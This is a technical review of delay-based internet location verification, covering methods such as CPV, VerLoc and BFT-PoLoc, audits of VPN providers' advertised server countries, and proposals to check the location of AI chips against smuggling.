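The tests took place in April 2013 on about 80 PlanetLab machines in the United States and Canada. The researchers chose 34 nearly equilateral triangles with areas from about 32,000 to 500,000 square kilometres. For each triangle, the machines that were not landmarks claimed to be at its centre. This produced 146 claims from machines inside the triangles and 2,301 from machines outside. Half of the machines outside were less than 700 km from the nearest side. Each check ran for 600 rounds.

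| Honest clients included | False rejections | False acceptances |
|---|---|---|
| All 146 | 13% | 7.3% |
| Only those well inside the triangle | 2% | 1% |

"Well inside" means that the client's distance from the nearest side was at least a tenth of that side's length. Both rows include all the dishonest clients. False acceptances fell in the second row because the researchers could set stricter tolerances when they did not have to accommodate honest clients near the edge. (The 2014 paper's abstract gives 2% false rejections and 1.1% false acceptances, but its conclusion swaps the two.)

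These rates are probably optimistic, because the researchers chose the best ε and τ for each triangle using the same data on which they calculated the errors. The 2% also represents no more than three clients out of at most 146. The dishonest clients made false claims but did not delay timestamps or use a proxy, so the experiment did not test CPV's resistance to those attacks, which is supported only by the proof and by argument.

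CPV was worse at catching false claims close to the client's true position. It rejected 97% (1,749 of 1,803) of the false claims more than 200 km away and accepted the other 54. These results must come from the looser setting in the first row, because the stricter setting accepted only about 25 false claims in total. The looser setting's 7.3% false acceptance rate amounts to about 168 claims, so CPV accepted about 114 of the 498 closer claims, or nearly one in four.

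The triangles were also large compared with some places a verifier might care about. An equilateral triangle of the smallest area tested has sides of about 270 km, nearly twice the width of Taiwan. The whole triangle has to be inside the permitted region, because CPV cannot determine which side of a border a client is on if the border crosses the triangle. Several overlapping triangles can solve this if the area they share lies entirely inside the region, but the client then has to pass the test for each triangle.

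CPV was better at refuting false location claims than confirming true ones. About 90% of the dishonest clients passed no rounds, but only 30% of the honest ones passed more than half of theirs. For clients well inside a triangle, the error rates levelled off after 10 to 20 rounds, which took one to two minutes because the test waited two seconds between messages.

### Server Location Verification

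CPV needs the target to run a program that forwards timestamps. Browsers can do this easily, but a web server's operator will not run such a program for a stranger. Abdou and van Oorschot (2016), in *Server Location Verification and Server Location Pinning*, designed a test that needs only RTTs and lets a browser check whether a website's server is where it should be. This could expose an impostor that has diverted the site's traffic.

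The landmarks time the opening exchange of an ordinary web connection instead of a ping. The claimed location comes from a commercial database of internet addresses, and three landmarks surround it. The test relies on a theorem about right angles. If X is inside the circle whose diameter is the line from A to B, the angle at X is greater than 90 degrees, and therefore

AX² + XB² ≤ AB².

The method uses RTTs instead of the distances. It accepts the claim if the inequality holds for at least one of the three pairs of landmarks, and otherwise tries another triangle. Added delay can only increase the left-hand side, so it can't help the server pass.

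Before the comparison, the method subtracts 5 ms from each RTT between a landmark and the server to allow for slow connections at either end. This makes the test much looser over short distances. Suppose landmarks A and B are 800 km apart and the RTT between them is 10 ms. A server with equal RTTs to both would pass at up to 7.1 ms without the allowance and 12.1 ms with it. At 12.1 ms, the server could be about 1,140 km from the midpoint of A and B, while the circle's radius is only 400 km. It would need fast, direct connections to both landmarks to pass from there, so the allowance most helps well-connected servers that lie about their location.

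The evaluation used 20 PlanetLab machines in North America as landmarks and university websites as targets, on the assumption that universities host their sites on campus. The method accepted 81 of 83 true claims, and both rejections involved the same malfunctioning landmark in an area with few others. It also rejected all 100 false claims, but those servers were in Europe, East Asia, Latin America and Oceania, far from the landmarks' circles, and none was set up to deceive the landmarks. The test did not include impostors a few hundred kilometres away. Abdou and van Oorschot describe the result as preliminary. With only 100 trials, the true false-acceptance rate could be as high as about 3%.

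### Dishonest landmarks and VerLoc

CPV and Server Location Verification both assume their landmarks are honest. This is reasonable if the verifier runs them, but some networks have no such verifier. In blockchains and anonymity networks, many independent operators run the machines, and some might earn more by claiming to be somewhere else.

A dishonest landmark is more dangerous than a dishonest target because it can report a delay shorter than the real one, and a single such report can exclude the target's true position from the feasible region. It can also misstate its own position, which distorts every distance measured from it and the calibration of other landmarks.

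*VerLoc* (Kohls and Diaz, 2021) uses no trusted landmarks. Every machine in the network is both a target and a landmark for others. A shared random number determines which machines measure each other, so an attacker cannot choose its own partners. Each pair exchanges 200 messages in each direction and publishes the smallest RTTs. Every message contains a random number that the reply must repeat. Anyone can then search for the position that best fits all of a machine's measurements and work out its most likely country.

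VerLoc also gives each machine a confidence score, equal to the share of its pairings in which the RTTs in both directions imply a plausible speed, given the claimed positions. A plausible speed is no higher than the speed of light in fibre and no lower than a limit based on measurements of real internet traffic. A machine that claims to be nearer to an honest partner than it is will seem implausibly slow, because it cannot shorten the honest partner's measurement. VerLoc rejects machines with scores below 0.2. The threshold is this low because honest machines fail the speed test in more than half of their pairings.

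Kohls and Diaz tested VerLoc on 1,000 simulated machines in 15 European countries, nearly all of which had at least 80 partners. When no machines lied, the median location error was 103 km and VerLoc identified the right country 92% of the time. They first had 50 machines lie about which country they were in. Between a third and half of the false claims succeeded without the confidence score, and none succeeded with it.

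| Share of machines that lied | False claims accepted | Honest machines with scores below 0.2 | Honest machines confirmed in their claimed country |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0 of 950 | 86% |
| 20% | 0 | 23 of 800 | 78% |
| 25% | 0 | 58 of 750 | 74% |
| 30% | 3 | 105 of 700 | 68% |
| 35% | 3 | 151 of 650 | 62% |

The last column is calculated from the paper's counts. The paper reports that VerLoc accepted 96% of honest machines when 20% of machines lied, but that figure leaves out honest machines that passed the confidence test and then appeared to be in the wrong country. An operator who wants a true claim confirmed would care about the 78%.

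The claim that VerLoc tolerates 20% dishonest machines therefore means that, in the simulation, no false claims succeeded at that level and few honest machines had low scores. The claim also depends on the attacker being unable to add machines to the network cheaply. An attacker that added 300 machines to a network of 700 honest ones would reach the level at which false claims began to succeed.

Nym, an anonymity network, ran a simplified version of VerLoc on its own machines. Kohls and Diaz analysed 943 of these in Europe and found a median error of 60 km and a mean of 178 km. They measured the errors against the towns that operators reported, with no independent record of the true positions. The test also included no deliberate attack. Even with a more generous tolerance for slow traffic than in the simulation, about a third of the machines fell below the confidence threshold. Some operators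 may have reported the wrong town, but the result suggests that VerLoc would reject many honest machines.

### BFT-PoLoc

*BFT-PoLoc* (Sheng, Sevani and colleagues, 2024) returned to disks around landmarks and made them resistant to false reports. "BFT" stands for "Byzantine fortified trigonometry", where "Byzantine" describes participants that may misbehave in any way. The authors worked at Witness Chain, a company that connected the system to the Ethereum and Solana blockchains.

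The target and the landmark both sign the messages between them. The method then calculates how far the target could be from the place it claims. If a landmark's measurement puts the target within a distance *D*, and the claimed place is at distance *K* from the landmark, the greatest possible displacement in a given direction is

*R* = √(*D*² − *K*² sin² α) − *K* cos α,

where α is the angle between that direction and the direction leading straight away from the landmark. With *D* = 500 km and *K* = 400 km, the target could be 100 km beyond the claimed place, 300 km to either side of it, or 900 km back towards and past the landmark. Landmarks on different sides of the claimed place limit different directions.

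If all the landmarks are honest, the smallest *R* in each direction sets the limit. But a dishonest landmark can support a false claim by reporting that the target is very close, which makes its *R* small. BFT-PoLoc therefore discards the smallest values in each direction, up to the assumed share of dishonest landmarks, and the smallest remaining *R* sets the limit. The uncertainty is the largest of these limits across all directions, and the verifier accepts the claim if the uncertainty is below a threshold. With ten landmarks and an assumed share of 30%, the remaining area is where at least seven disks overlap.

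Sheng and colleagues prove that the target cannot be further from its claimed location than the uncertainty. The proof assumes that every honest landmark overestimates the distance to the target, and whether this holds depends on the calibration. Each landmark uses a curve through the greatest distance it has observed for each delay, instead of a best line. With either method, a target can be outside the landmark's disk if its path is faster than any the landmark has measured.

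Dishonest landmarks can raise this curve by exaggerating how far away they are, so the method discards the measurements with the highest ratio of distance to delay. Because this also removes honest fast paths, the paper suggests multiplying the resulting distances by a correction factor, such as 1.2.

### How precisely BFT-PoLoc confirms a claim

The main test used landmarks rented from cloud providers, with 34 in the United States, two in Canada and one in Mexico. The honest targets were 450 RIPE Atlas devices in the United States. Another test used 450 RIPE Atlas devices as landmarks.

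| Landmarks | Honest targets with uncertainty below 100 km | Honest targets with uncertainty below 1,000 km |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 20% | 80% |
| 37 | 25% | 85% |
| 450 | 45% | 95% |

The dishonest targets were 206 devices in Mexico, Canada, Puerto Rico and Cuba that claimed to be in the United States. All of them had an uncertainty above 1,000 km, so a 1,000 km limit caught every false claim. That limit also rejected 5% of honest targets with 450 landmarks and 15% with 37. Raising it to 1,500 km reduced false rejections to 2% with 450 landmarks but let through one false claim in ten.

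This result depends on how far the false claims were from the truth, which the paper shows only on maps. A 1,000 km limit on uncertainty cannot reliably catch a target in Fuzhou that claims to be in Taipei, 250 km away. A 100 km limit would catch it if the calibration were sound, but would also reject 55% of honest targets even with 450 landmarks. Checking which countries the remaining area covers would again be a better test than a fixed limit.

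The calibration accounts for much of the method's precision. With 450 landmarks and a limit of 1,000 km, about 95% of honest targets passed with the observed curves, 85% with best lines, and 67% with the physical limit, the speed of light in fibre.

Allowing for dishonest landmarks also reduces precision, because the smallest values, which the method discards, often come from the nearest honest landmarks. The abstract says the method works when most landmarks are honest, but this refers to a simulation of the calibration step. In the location tests, Sheng and colleagues considered only 2%, 5% and 10% dishonest landmarks. They report an error rate of 12% when allowing for 2% (nine of 450 landmarks), compared with 5% when trusting them all. They also assume that the dishonest landmarks are spread at random. An attacker would do better to put its landmarks around the place it wanted to claim,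 where they could outnumber the honest ones nearby.

### Remaining assumptions

The four methods trust different things.

| Method | Who replies | Landmark positions | Network speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPV | Any program that forwards the timestamps | All correct | The client's paths are not much faster, for their length, than those between landmarks |
| Server Location Verification | The machine that accepts the web connection | All correct | As for CPV, with an allowance of 5 ms for slow connections |
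| VerLoc | Any machine that repeats the random number | Correct for about 80% of machines or more | A model fitted once, from 16 servers, describes the whole network |
| BFT-PoLoc | The holder of the target's signing key | Correct except for an assumed share | No target's path is faster than those in the calibration |

Sheng and colleagues wrongly state that CPV assumes the target cannot inflate delays. CPV's central proof is about a client that does. The more important difference is that CPV's landmarks sign their timestamps but the client signs nothing. An ordinary proxy passes the timestamps on to the client, and the added delay helps to expose it. A machine at the claimed place would pass if it forwarded the timestamps itself instead of involving the client. Abdou and colleagues suggest requiring each client to solve a computational puzzle, which would make such a service expensive to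 run but would not identify who was answering.

BFT-PoLoc requires the target's signature, but the researchers timed ordinary unsigned pings in the main tests because RIPE Atlas devices cannot run the company's program. They also tested eight targets in Europe and South America that used ordinary commercial proxy services in the United States. These services passed the measurements through to the distant machine. Every target had an uncertainty of about 5,000 km or more without the proxies, and this rose to over 9,000 km in the worst cases with them. Two targets replied too slowly through the proxies to qualify.

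## Auditing the claimed countries of commercial proxy servers

Researchers invented the false location claims in the tests of CPV and BFT-PoLoc, but companies that sell access to proxy servers make false claims in practice and profit from them. In *How to Catch when Proxies Lie*, Weinberg, Cho and colleagues (2018) used delay measurements to check the advertised countries of 2,269 proxy servers belonging to seven virtual private network (VPN) services. Customers use these services so that websites see the server's address instead of their own.

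The study grew out of research on censorship. Weinberg, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, was in Pittsburgh using a VPN server that was supposedly in Saudi Arabia. When he tried to open a gambling site, he did not get the notice that Saudi users see. According to the university, the server was in a German data centre.

### Why operators overstate their coverage

One of the seven services advertised servers in all but seven of the world's sovereign states, and its list included North Korea and Vatican City. A long list of countries attracts customers, but renting machines in many places is expensive and some places have poor connections. An operator saves money and offers a faster service by keeping its servers in a few well-connected countries and advertising many more.

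Many customers may not mind if a proxy server is outside its claimed country. A streaming site typically looks up the server's address in a commercial location database, so someone who wants to watch foreign television only needs the database to list the right country. Researchers who study censorship, however, need the server to be physically in the country.

Geolocation databases are a poor check on the operators' claims. MaxMind's database matched at least 99% of the claims of six of the seven services, and 82% of the seventh's. Weinberg and colleagues suspected that operators influence the databases, for instance through router names, but had no direct evidence.

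### Measuring through the proxy

Fewer than a tenth of the servers answered pings, and the researchers could not run their own software on them, so they could only send traffic through the servers as a customer would. They opened ordinary web connections from a computer in Frankfurt, through each server, to landmarks in known places, and timed the responses.

Each measured time was the sum of two RTTs, one between Frankfurt and the server and one between the server and the landmark. To isolate the second, the researchers had the Frankfurt computer ping itself through the server. This message makes the trip between Frankfurt and the server twice in each direction, so it should take about twice as long as a direct ping. Among the servers that answered both kinds of ping, the direct time was 0.49 times the indirect one, and the fit was very close. The correction is therefore

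RTT from server to landmark = measured time − 0.49 × self-ping time.

Suppose the server is in Lyon and the landmark is in Manchester. If the measured time is 34 ms and the self-ping takes 24 ms, the corrected RTT is 34 − 11.8 = 22.2 ms, which puts the server within 2,220 km of Manchester.

A small error in the factor matters more for distant servers. If the self-ping takes 500 ms, using 0.50 instead of 0.49 subtracts another 5 ms from the RTT and shrinks the radius of every disk by 500 km. Weinberg and colleagues planned to measure this error using their own VPN servers in known locations, but had not yet done so.

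The landmarks were machines in RIPE Atlas. The researchers first measured delays using three landmarks on each continent to identify a server's continent, then used 25 more chosen at random on that continent. Nearby landmarks were more likely to shrink the final region, but some distant ones shrank it just as much because they lay in a useful direction.

### Four algorithms on machines of known position

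Most earlier tests had covered a single country or continent. To find a method that works worldwide, Weinberg and colleagues recruited 40 volunteers and 150 paid online workers, who reported where their computers were and ran a measuring program in their browsers. The researchers then compared four algorithms:

- Constraint-based geolocation, with its best lines and disks.
- Quasi-Octant, a version of Octant without the information about routes, which proxies often block. Its minimum distances turn each landmark's disk into a ring.
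- Spotter, a 2011 method that fits one curve to the delays of all landmarks and treats each distance as a probability distribution around that curve.
- A hybrid that uses Spotter's curve to draw Quasi-Octant's rings.

The researchers cared most about whether the region contained the true position, because a region that misses it can make an honest operator's claim look false. Constraint-based geolocation's regions contained the true position for 90% of the machines, while Quasi-Octant and the hybrid missed about half. Half of Spotter's regions were more than 10,000 km from the true position.

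Constraint-based geolocation, the simplest of the four methods, usually covered the true position because it drew much larger regions, although the centres of all four methods' regions were about equally far from the true positions. It uses only the fastest calibration measurements. The other three also use slower ones, which reflect queues and detours as well as distance, so they underestimate how far a message can travel in a given time. Quasi-Octant and Spotter also assume a minimum speed, which sets a minimum distance for each delay. Congestion can violate that assumption, so the minimum distances caused errors even though nobody was delaying replies on purpose.

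The comparison probably favoured constraint-based geolocation. Most participants used Windows browsers, which added a lot of noise, and the browser program could not distinguish one round trip from two. Weinberg and colleagues argue that the test is realistic because measurements through proxies are also noisy. They had no access to the original software for any of the methods and had to fill gaps in the published descriptions, so the results may understate what Octant and Spotter can do.

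### Repairing the disks that were too small

Constraint-based geolocation still missed one machine in ten. Weinberg and colleagues traced these misses to best lines that made some disks too small, for instance because the network near a landmark was congested during calibration. Their revised method, CBG++, makes two changes.

First, every best line must imply a speed of at least 84.5 km per millisecond. A signal at that speed would take 237 ms to reach the opposite side of the Earth. A message that takes longer could have gone by satellite, so its delay gives no information about distance.

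Second, CBG++ discards disks that conflict with the others, so a single bad disk no longer leaves the method without an answer. It first draws a disk around each landmark, sized using the speed of light in fibre, and finds the largest group of these disks that overlap. It then discards any best-line disk that does not touch this overlap and finds the largest group of the remaining best-line disks that share an area.

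The regions that CBG++ predicted contained the true position of every test machine. But the researchers designed it after studying the failures on these same machines, so its error rate on new ones is probably above zero.

### What the audit found

None of the services gave exact locations, so the audit tested only the claimed countries. A claim counted as credible if the region was entirely inside the claimed country, false if the region did not touch that country, and uncertain if the region overlapped that country and others.

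| Verdict | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Credible | 989 | 44% |
| Uncertain | 642 | 28% |
| False | 638 | 28% |

The paper's abstract rounds these figures up to one third of the servers definitely outside the advertised country and another third possibly outside it.

Of the 638 servers with false claims, 401 (63%) were not on the same continent as the claimed country. The ten countries where the services claimed the most servers accounted for 84% of the credible claims but only 11% of the false ones. Most false claims were for countries where few companies rent out servers, and the machines were usually in countries such as the Czech Republic, Germany or the United States.

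All seven services had at least a few doubtful servers. The share of correct country claims would range across services from 42% to 94% if every uncertain claim were true, and from 27% to 64% if every uncertain claim were false.

### Settling the uncertain cases

The first pass left about 995 claims uncertain, and the researchers settled 353 of them with other evidence. One region covered parts of Argentina and Chile, but all the known data centres inside it were in Chile. In another case, 20 servers belonged to the same service and network and had neighbouring addresses, so they were almost certainly in one building. Their regions all included part of Canada and only some reached into the United States, so the researchers assigned all 20 servers to Canada.

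This evidence is weaker than the delay measurements. The first argument fails if a data centre is missing from the list, and an operator that wanted to hide its servers' location could choose such a building. The Canadian group also exposes a flaw in CBG++. No point lay inside all 20 regions, so if the servers were in one building, at least one region excluded their true position.

The method also had difficulty distinguishing neighbouring countries. Data-centre locations and network records settled 55% of the cases in which the region spanned more than one continent, but only 23% of the cases in which it covered several countries on one continent. Almost any two countries on the same continent could appear in one region. The audit is therefore good evidence that delay can expose a server in Germany that claims to be in Saudi Arabia, but much weaker evidence that it can expose a claim that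 is false by a few hundred kilometres.

### Later audits

*ICLab* (2019) describes a stricter check that the censorship-monitoring project of the same name applied to the VPN servers it used. The project calculated the speed a message would have needed to reach the nearest border of the claimed country and return in the measured time, and rejected the claim if that speed exceeded 153 km per millisecond. The VPN services advertised servers in 216 countries, and only 55 of these passed the check. The limit is about a quarter below the speed of light in fibre, so some of the rejected claims may have been true.

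Such checks are slow, and the 2018 audit took a full day for each of the larger services. Cho, Weinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Selection of Landmarks for Efficient Active Geolocation*, applied the ICLab rule to 559 VPN servers with 780 landmarks and looked for smaller sets that gave the same verdicts. Fourteen random landmarks reproduced 90% of the verdicts. A set of 280, chosen partly at random and partly to spread the landmarks across networks and places, reproduced all of them. With this rule, removing landmarks can only turn rejections into acceptances, so an audit that uses fewer landmarks may accept more false claims. The study does not report how many claims were false.

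Singh, Ricci and Gamero-Garrido (*Not All Roads Lead to Rome*, 2026) needed VPN servers in 14 countries for a study of websites and checked the servers' locations first. They kept a server only if its country in a commercial database matched the advertised one and a RIPE Atlas device in the same city measured an RTT below 1 ms, which puts the server within 100 km of the device. (The paper gives 200 km, which would be right for a one-way time.) Of the 221 addresses they saw, 24 failed the database check and another 24 failed the delay check. These 48 were not necessarily false claims, because the checks were meant to confirm locations and the team accepted that they would reject some correctly advertised servers.

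The largest recent audit comes from IPinfo, a company that sells location data and so has an interest in showing that other sources are wrong. *Should You Trust Your VPN Location?* (Dowling, Martins and Donnini, updated April 2026) examined about 150,000 addresses from 20 VPN services. It found that 17 services had traffic leaving from a country other than the advertised one, and it could verify every location for only three. In 38 countries claimed by at least one service, IPinfo never measured a server.

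Five services offered a location in the Bahamas. IPinfo measured RTTs of 0.15 to 0.42 ms from Miami to four of their servers, and 0.42 ms from New York to the fifth. The first four were therefore within 42 km of Miami, while the nearest Bahamian island is about 80 km away. This is much stronger evidence than a region from CBG++, because it needs no calibration. IPinfo's headline percentages are harder to interpret, since they combine countries whose servers were elsewhere with countries IPinfo could not measure.

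*Through the Looking Glass* (Leung and Gasser, 2026), also by IPinfo employees, tested 4,487 public servers that network companies offer for diagnosing connections, using disks based on the speed of light in fibre. Nine of the 18 providers had at least one server that could not be where the provider said, but only 83 addresses failed in total. One website listed a server in London, while the company hosting the server placed it in Sydney. The website's operator had probably copied a wrong entry, so a refuted claim does not prove deceit.

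When Ye and colleagues allowed a larger, uniform margin for error of 250 km, 85% of their refutations of MaxMind's entries and 94% of their refutations of IPinfo's remained, so most of the refuted entries were far from the true locations. Two fifths of the refuted addresses had never answered a direct probe.

### Operators who did not fight back

The 2018 audit examined real operators who profited from false claims, whereas the simulations of 2010 and 2017 used simulated adversaries that manipulated delays. The audit found no sign that any operator manipulated delays, but it could not have detected successful manipulation, since it would have counted the server as credible or uncertain. Weinberg and colleagues thought that operators had no particular reason to manipulate delays because hardly anyone was checking, and that this might change if checks became common. They sent their results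 to all seven services and asked for an explanation, but none responded.

Added delay would have weakened the audit's refutations by changing verdicts from false to uncertain. North Korea is more than 8,000 km from Frankfurt, so a test based on the speed of light in fibre would refute a Frankfurt server's claim to be in North Korea unless its RTT to a local landmark exceeded 80 ms. An operator that slowed all its traffic this much would lose customers, but it could avoid losing them by slowing only the landmarks' traffic.

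A proxy can also make delays look shorter, and more easily than the targets in the 2017 test could. Web connections include protection against forged replies, but the proxy relays every message between the researchers' computer and the landmark, so it could answer in the landmark's place. It could also exploit the correction by delaying only the self-ping, which would make the researchers subtract too much and shrink every disk. Weinberg and colleagues suggest landmarks that send back the time in a form the proxy cannot forge, but this would require synchronising the clocks of the landmarks and the researchers' computer, which they describe as a substantial engineering challenge.

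## Delay-based location for AI chips: the 2024 proposal and the 2026 measurements

A company holding smuggled AI chips would have a strong reason to resist a location check, unlike the VPN operators in the proxy audits, whom almost nobody checked. *Location Verification for AI Chips* (Brass and Aarne, IAPS, 2024) applied delay-based location to this case, and later papers on locating chips regularly build on it.

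### General geolocation and the anti-smuggling check

Brass and Aarne divide the task into two problems. In the general geolocation problem, a regulator has to find a chip without knowing in advance where it might be. This might reveal large clusters of undeclared chips, but IAPS expects that to require accuracy of a few kilometres. In the anti-smuggling problem, the regulator only has to show that a chip is outside a restricted country.

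IAPS chose delay measurement because it is hard to falsify, although it expects the method to be accurate only to between 10 and 1,000 km. Satellite positioning can be accurate to about 3 m, but researchers have imitated the signals with equipment costing about $200, and the real signals may not reach a chip inside a data centre. Positioning from mobile-phone masts or Wi-Fi is accurate to about 50 to 500 m, but it relies on insecure infrastructure, and the chip would typically need an antenna.

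The low end of that range is similar to the median error below 10 km that IAPS cites from Ma and colleagues (2023) for areas that landmarks cover very well. The 105 km median error that Hu and colleagues measured on unfamiliar addresses is a more cautious estimate for a chip whose surroundings the verifier does not know. An error of that size would rarely matter for a chip in Canada, but it would for one in Gdańsk, about 100 km from the Russian city of Kaliningrad.

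How secure the check needs to be depends on the chip's owner. IAPS considers owners who fear discovery and would spend little on evasion, such as American technology companies, and owners who would spend a lot but still want to avoid being caught, such as shell companies. It expects an imperfect check to deter the first group and probably the second. States that do not care who notices are harder to deter, but IAPS expects the check to raise their cost of running a hidden cluster and to catch occasional mistakes.

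### The research behind the proposal

IAPS did not test accuracy or evasion itself, apart from some experiments with published ping times. It took the idea of calibrating landmarks against each other from Gueye and colleagues, and its account of the effect of added delay from Gill and colleagues. Much of the rest came from research on cloud storage, where a provider might break a contract by moving a customer's data to a cheaper country. IAPS acknowledges that such a provider resembles only the least determined of the adversaries it considers.

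One of the cloud-storage studies, by Gondree and Peterson (2013), checks whether data are at a claimed place and accepts the claim if the place is inside the feasible region, however large the region is. IAPS compares its anti-smuggling check to this method and considers both less vulnerable to manipulation than general geolocation. Neither method has to identify a single point, but answering slowly makes an owner more likely to pass Gondree and Peterson's test and less likely to pass the anti-smuggling check.

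Jiang and colleagues (2021) also worked on cloud data. IAPS cites them for a way to prove a machine's identity using a protected part of its processor, and for measuring how far an attacker who controls some of the landmarks can shift the estimated position. An attacker who controlled a third of the landmarks shifted it by about 700 km.

The proposal is less exact about the 2010 test. According to IAPS, Gill and colleagues showed that added delay could move a target's apparent position by up to 1,000 km with a 74% chance of escaping detection. The 74% applies to attempted moves of less than 1,000 km by an attacker that did not know the calibration. Under that attack, the estimated location usually fell well short of the forged one, so targets did not necessarily appear to move that far. IAPS used the figure to conclude that a chip could escape detection only if it were within several hundred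 kilometres of its claimed location. This is a rough guide, which IAPS describes as open to further examination.

IAPS also leaves open whether the chip or the landmark sends the first message. In its basic description, the chip sends a message that includes the current time, so the verifier would have to trust the chip's clock. IAPS later notes that landmarks could do all the timing, which is enough for the signed fresh challenge.

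### The Japan–China example

IAPS illustrated the anti-smuggling check with the two cases from Osaka described earlier. The delays are real averages between data centres, supplied by the network company WonderNetwork, but the chips are hypothetical.

IAPS was right to verify the Tokyo chip and to leave the Shanghai chip unverified, but the Tokyo result has a small margin. The nearest part of China to Osaka is a strip of Jilin province beside the Russian and North Korean borders, about 960 km away. The Tokyo chip's disk has a radius of 933 km, so it stops about 25 km short of that strip. An extra 0.3 ms of round-trip delay would have left the chip unverified.

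The disk also includes part of North Korea. IAPS dismisses this in a footnote because a chip there would be unlikely to reach Osaka in under 5 ms one way and would show other oddities, such as a suspicious internet address. That argument may well be right, but it relies on knowledge of the network as well as on the speed of light.

The result also depends on the assumed signal speed. IAPS suggests using the speed of light in a vacuum if verifiers are worried about radio or laser links. The Tokyo chip's disk would then have a radius of about 1,400 km and include the Chinese cities of Shenyang and Dalian, so the chip would fail even though it is in Tokyo. IAPS expects such failures to be common at this speed, perhaps in more than half of cases.

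A closer landmark would solve most of this. Tokyo is about 400 km from Osaka, and IAPS assumed that Tokyo had no landmark. With a landmark in Tokyo, an RTT of 1 ms would place the chip within 150 km of it, even if the signal travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum. The example therefore shows how the verifier would reason, but not how many honest chips in Japan would pass.

The Shanghai case would hold even if the owner leased a direct fibre line to replace the ordinary internet route. The signal would still need about 14 ms to travel to Osaka and back, so the disk's radius would shrink from 4,848 km to roughly 1,400 km, which is still more than the distance to the Chinese border.

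### Attacks that IAPS anticipated

IAPS describes four ways to interfere with the measurements: delaying every reply, delaying replies to only some landmarks, speeding up the connection, and taking control of landmarks.

Delaying every reply enlarges the feasible region. The owner of a chip that is supposed to be in Gdańsk but is in Kaliningrad could delay replies until the region covered both cities. Like O'Gara and colleagues, IAPS would treat the chip as possibly being in the restricted location whenever a reply took too long.

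IAPS considers selective delay harder to keep up but within reach of a determined state. It would be most useful to an owner whose chips are registered far from where they operate, for instance chips registered in Canada and operating in South Africa. Delaying every reply enough to make both places possible would expand the area of possible locations to much of the world and look suspicious. IAPS therefore recommends a central registry of chips and their locations, which would force a smuggler to obtain chips registered near where it wants to use them.

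IAPS was concerned about faster connections because most of the research it surveyed assumes that adversaries do not have them. Dark fibre, which is unused optical fibre leased for private traffic, avoids the congestion and detours of the public internet. IAPS found no calculation of how far using it could shift a location estimate. It reasons that if landmarks are unevenly spread, shorter delays would pull the estimate towards the area with the most landmarks and make the false result look more precise. This is a danger for methods that infer distance from the usual speed of traffic, but a disk based on the speed of light in fibre still includes the chip's true position, however good the fibre is.

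Landmarks inside China would locate chips there more precisely, but Chinese authorities could take them over and tamper with them. The anti-smuggling check avoids this tradeoff because it needs landmarks only in permitted countries.

These attacks are why IAPS considers general geolocation unsolved and favours the anti-smuggling check in the near term.

### The cost of landmarks

IAPS considers a location covered if it is farther from the nearest restricted territory than the distance bound. This works only if the distance is measured from the landmark, because the disk is centred there. IAPS suggests several landmarks each for North America, South America, Africa, Australia and Western Europe, which are mostly far from restricted countries. East Asia, Eastern Europe and parts of Southeast Asia would need one for each major city or subregion. IAPS estimates a total of several dozen landmarks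 at most.

Its rough figures are $1,500 to $3,000 to set up each server and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run it. At those prices, 36 landmarks would cost $270,000 to $810,000 over three years, which is consistent with the estimate of less than $1 million to set up and maintain the system for several years.

The later estimate of 100 to 500 landmarks at about $25,000 a year each is much higher in both number and price. The resulting range is $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, which Avellar and Grunewald attribute to the 2024 report, although it does not appear there. They also estimate that developing the firmware alone would cost less than $1 million, whereas in 2024 that sum covered the whole system. Either total is small compared with the value of the chips, but the 2024 total covers only a few dozen landmarks, which would be too few judging by the later estimates.

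### From proposal to implementation plan

An undated implementation plan from IAPS develops the proposal further. It draws on interviews with seven researchers, including Abdou, Kohls and Weinberg, but has a warning not to take it as a statement of their views.

Under the plan, a chip opens an encrypted connection to one landmark. That landmark passes the chip's address to others near the chip's claimed location, and each times about 20 messages and keeps the smallest RTT. The landmarks then combine their results using the method from BFT-PoLoc, which tolerates some dishonest landmarks. The plan recommends repeating the check over hours or days and flagging a chip only if suspicious readings persist. This would reduce errors from temporary congestion, but a permanent detour would produce a suspicious reading every time.

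Most AI accelerators cannot communicate with the landmarks directly, so an ordinary processor in the same server has to relay their messages. The plan requires this processor to pass on only messages that the accelerator has signed. Otherwise the landmarks would be timing the server, and the accelerator could be elsewhere. Owners would also need to open their firewalls to the landmarks' messages, which many data centres block.

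The plan converts delay to distance using a curve that covers about 95% of the calibration measurements. The other 5% of paths are faster than the curve allows, so the disk for a chip on such a path would be too small. If ten landmarks measured a chip and each had an independent 5% chance of this error, at least one disk would exclude the chip's true position about 40% of the time. BFT-PoLoc discards some of the tightest limits, which would remove many of these errors, but it was designed to use those discards against dishonest landmarks.

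The plan says that an accuracy of tens to the low hundreds of kilometres is achievable, and that this is enough to tell which country a chip is in. It cites an accuracy of 100 km in Europe with 80 landmarks (Kohls and Diaz) and similar precision in the United States with 450 (Sheng and colleagues). The European figure is a median, so about half of the machines had larger errors. In the American test, only 45% of honest targets had an uncertainty below 100 km. The plan says accuracy in the permitted countries still needs testing.

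### Is it enough to have 500 landmarks?

In AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025), Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, and James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, support location checks. The article also reports that previous research, which it does not identify, indicates good accuracy worldwide with fewer than 500 landmarks.

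Three published results come close to that number, but none demonstrates the claim. Sheng and colleagues used 450 landmarks, but only to confirm locations in the United States. Covering every inhabited continent at the same density would take more than 6,000. The 100 to 500 servers in the later IAPS estimate are a planning figure. Cho and colleagues needed 32% of a pool of 780 landmarks to reproduce the whole pool's results for VPN servers around the world, but this shows only that the two sets agreed.

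The larger pool was also uneven, with 438 of its 780 machines in Europe, 122 in Asia and 18 in Africa. Cho and colleagues report earlier findings that one-way delays above 30 ms mostly reflect congestion and routing instead of distance. They conclude that landmarks far from a target are much less useful than those nearby, however sophisticated the method. The total number of landmarks is therefore of little use without their locations.

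Ye and colleagues used 42 landmarks, roughly as many as IAPS first proposed. Even among the internet scanners that contacted at least 20 of them, half could be located only to a region larger than a disk with a radius of 427 km. The landmarks were not placed to protect particular borders, so a network planned for that purpose would do better.

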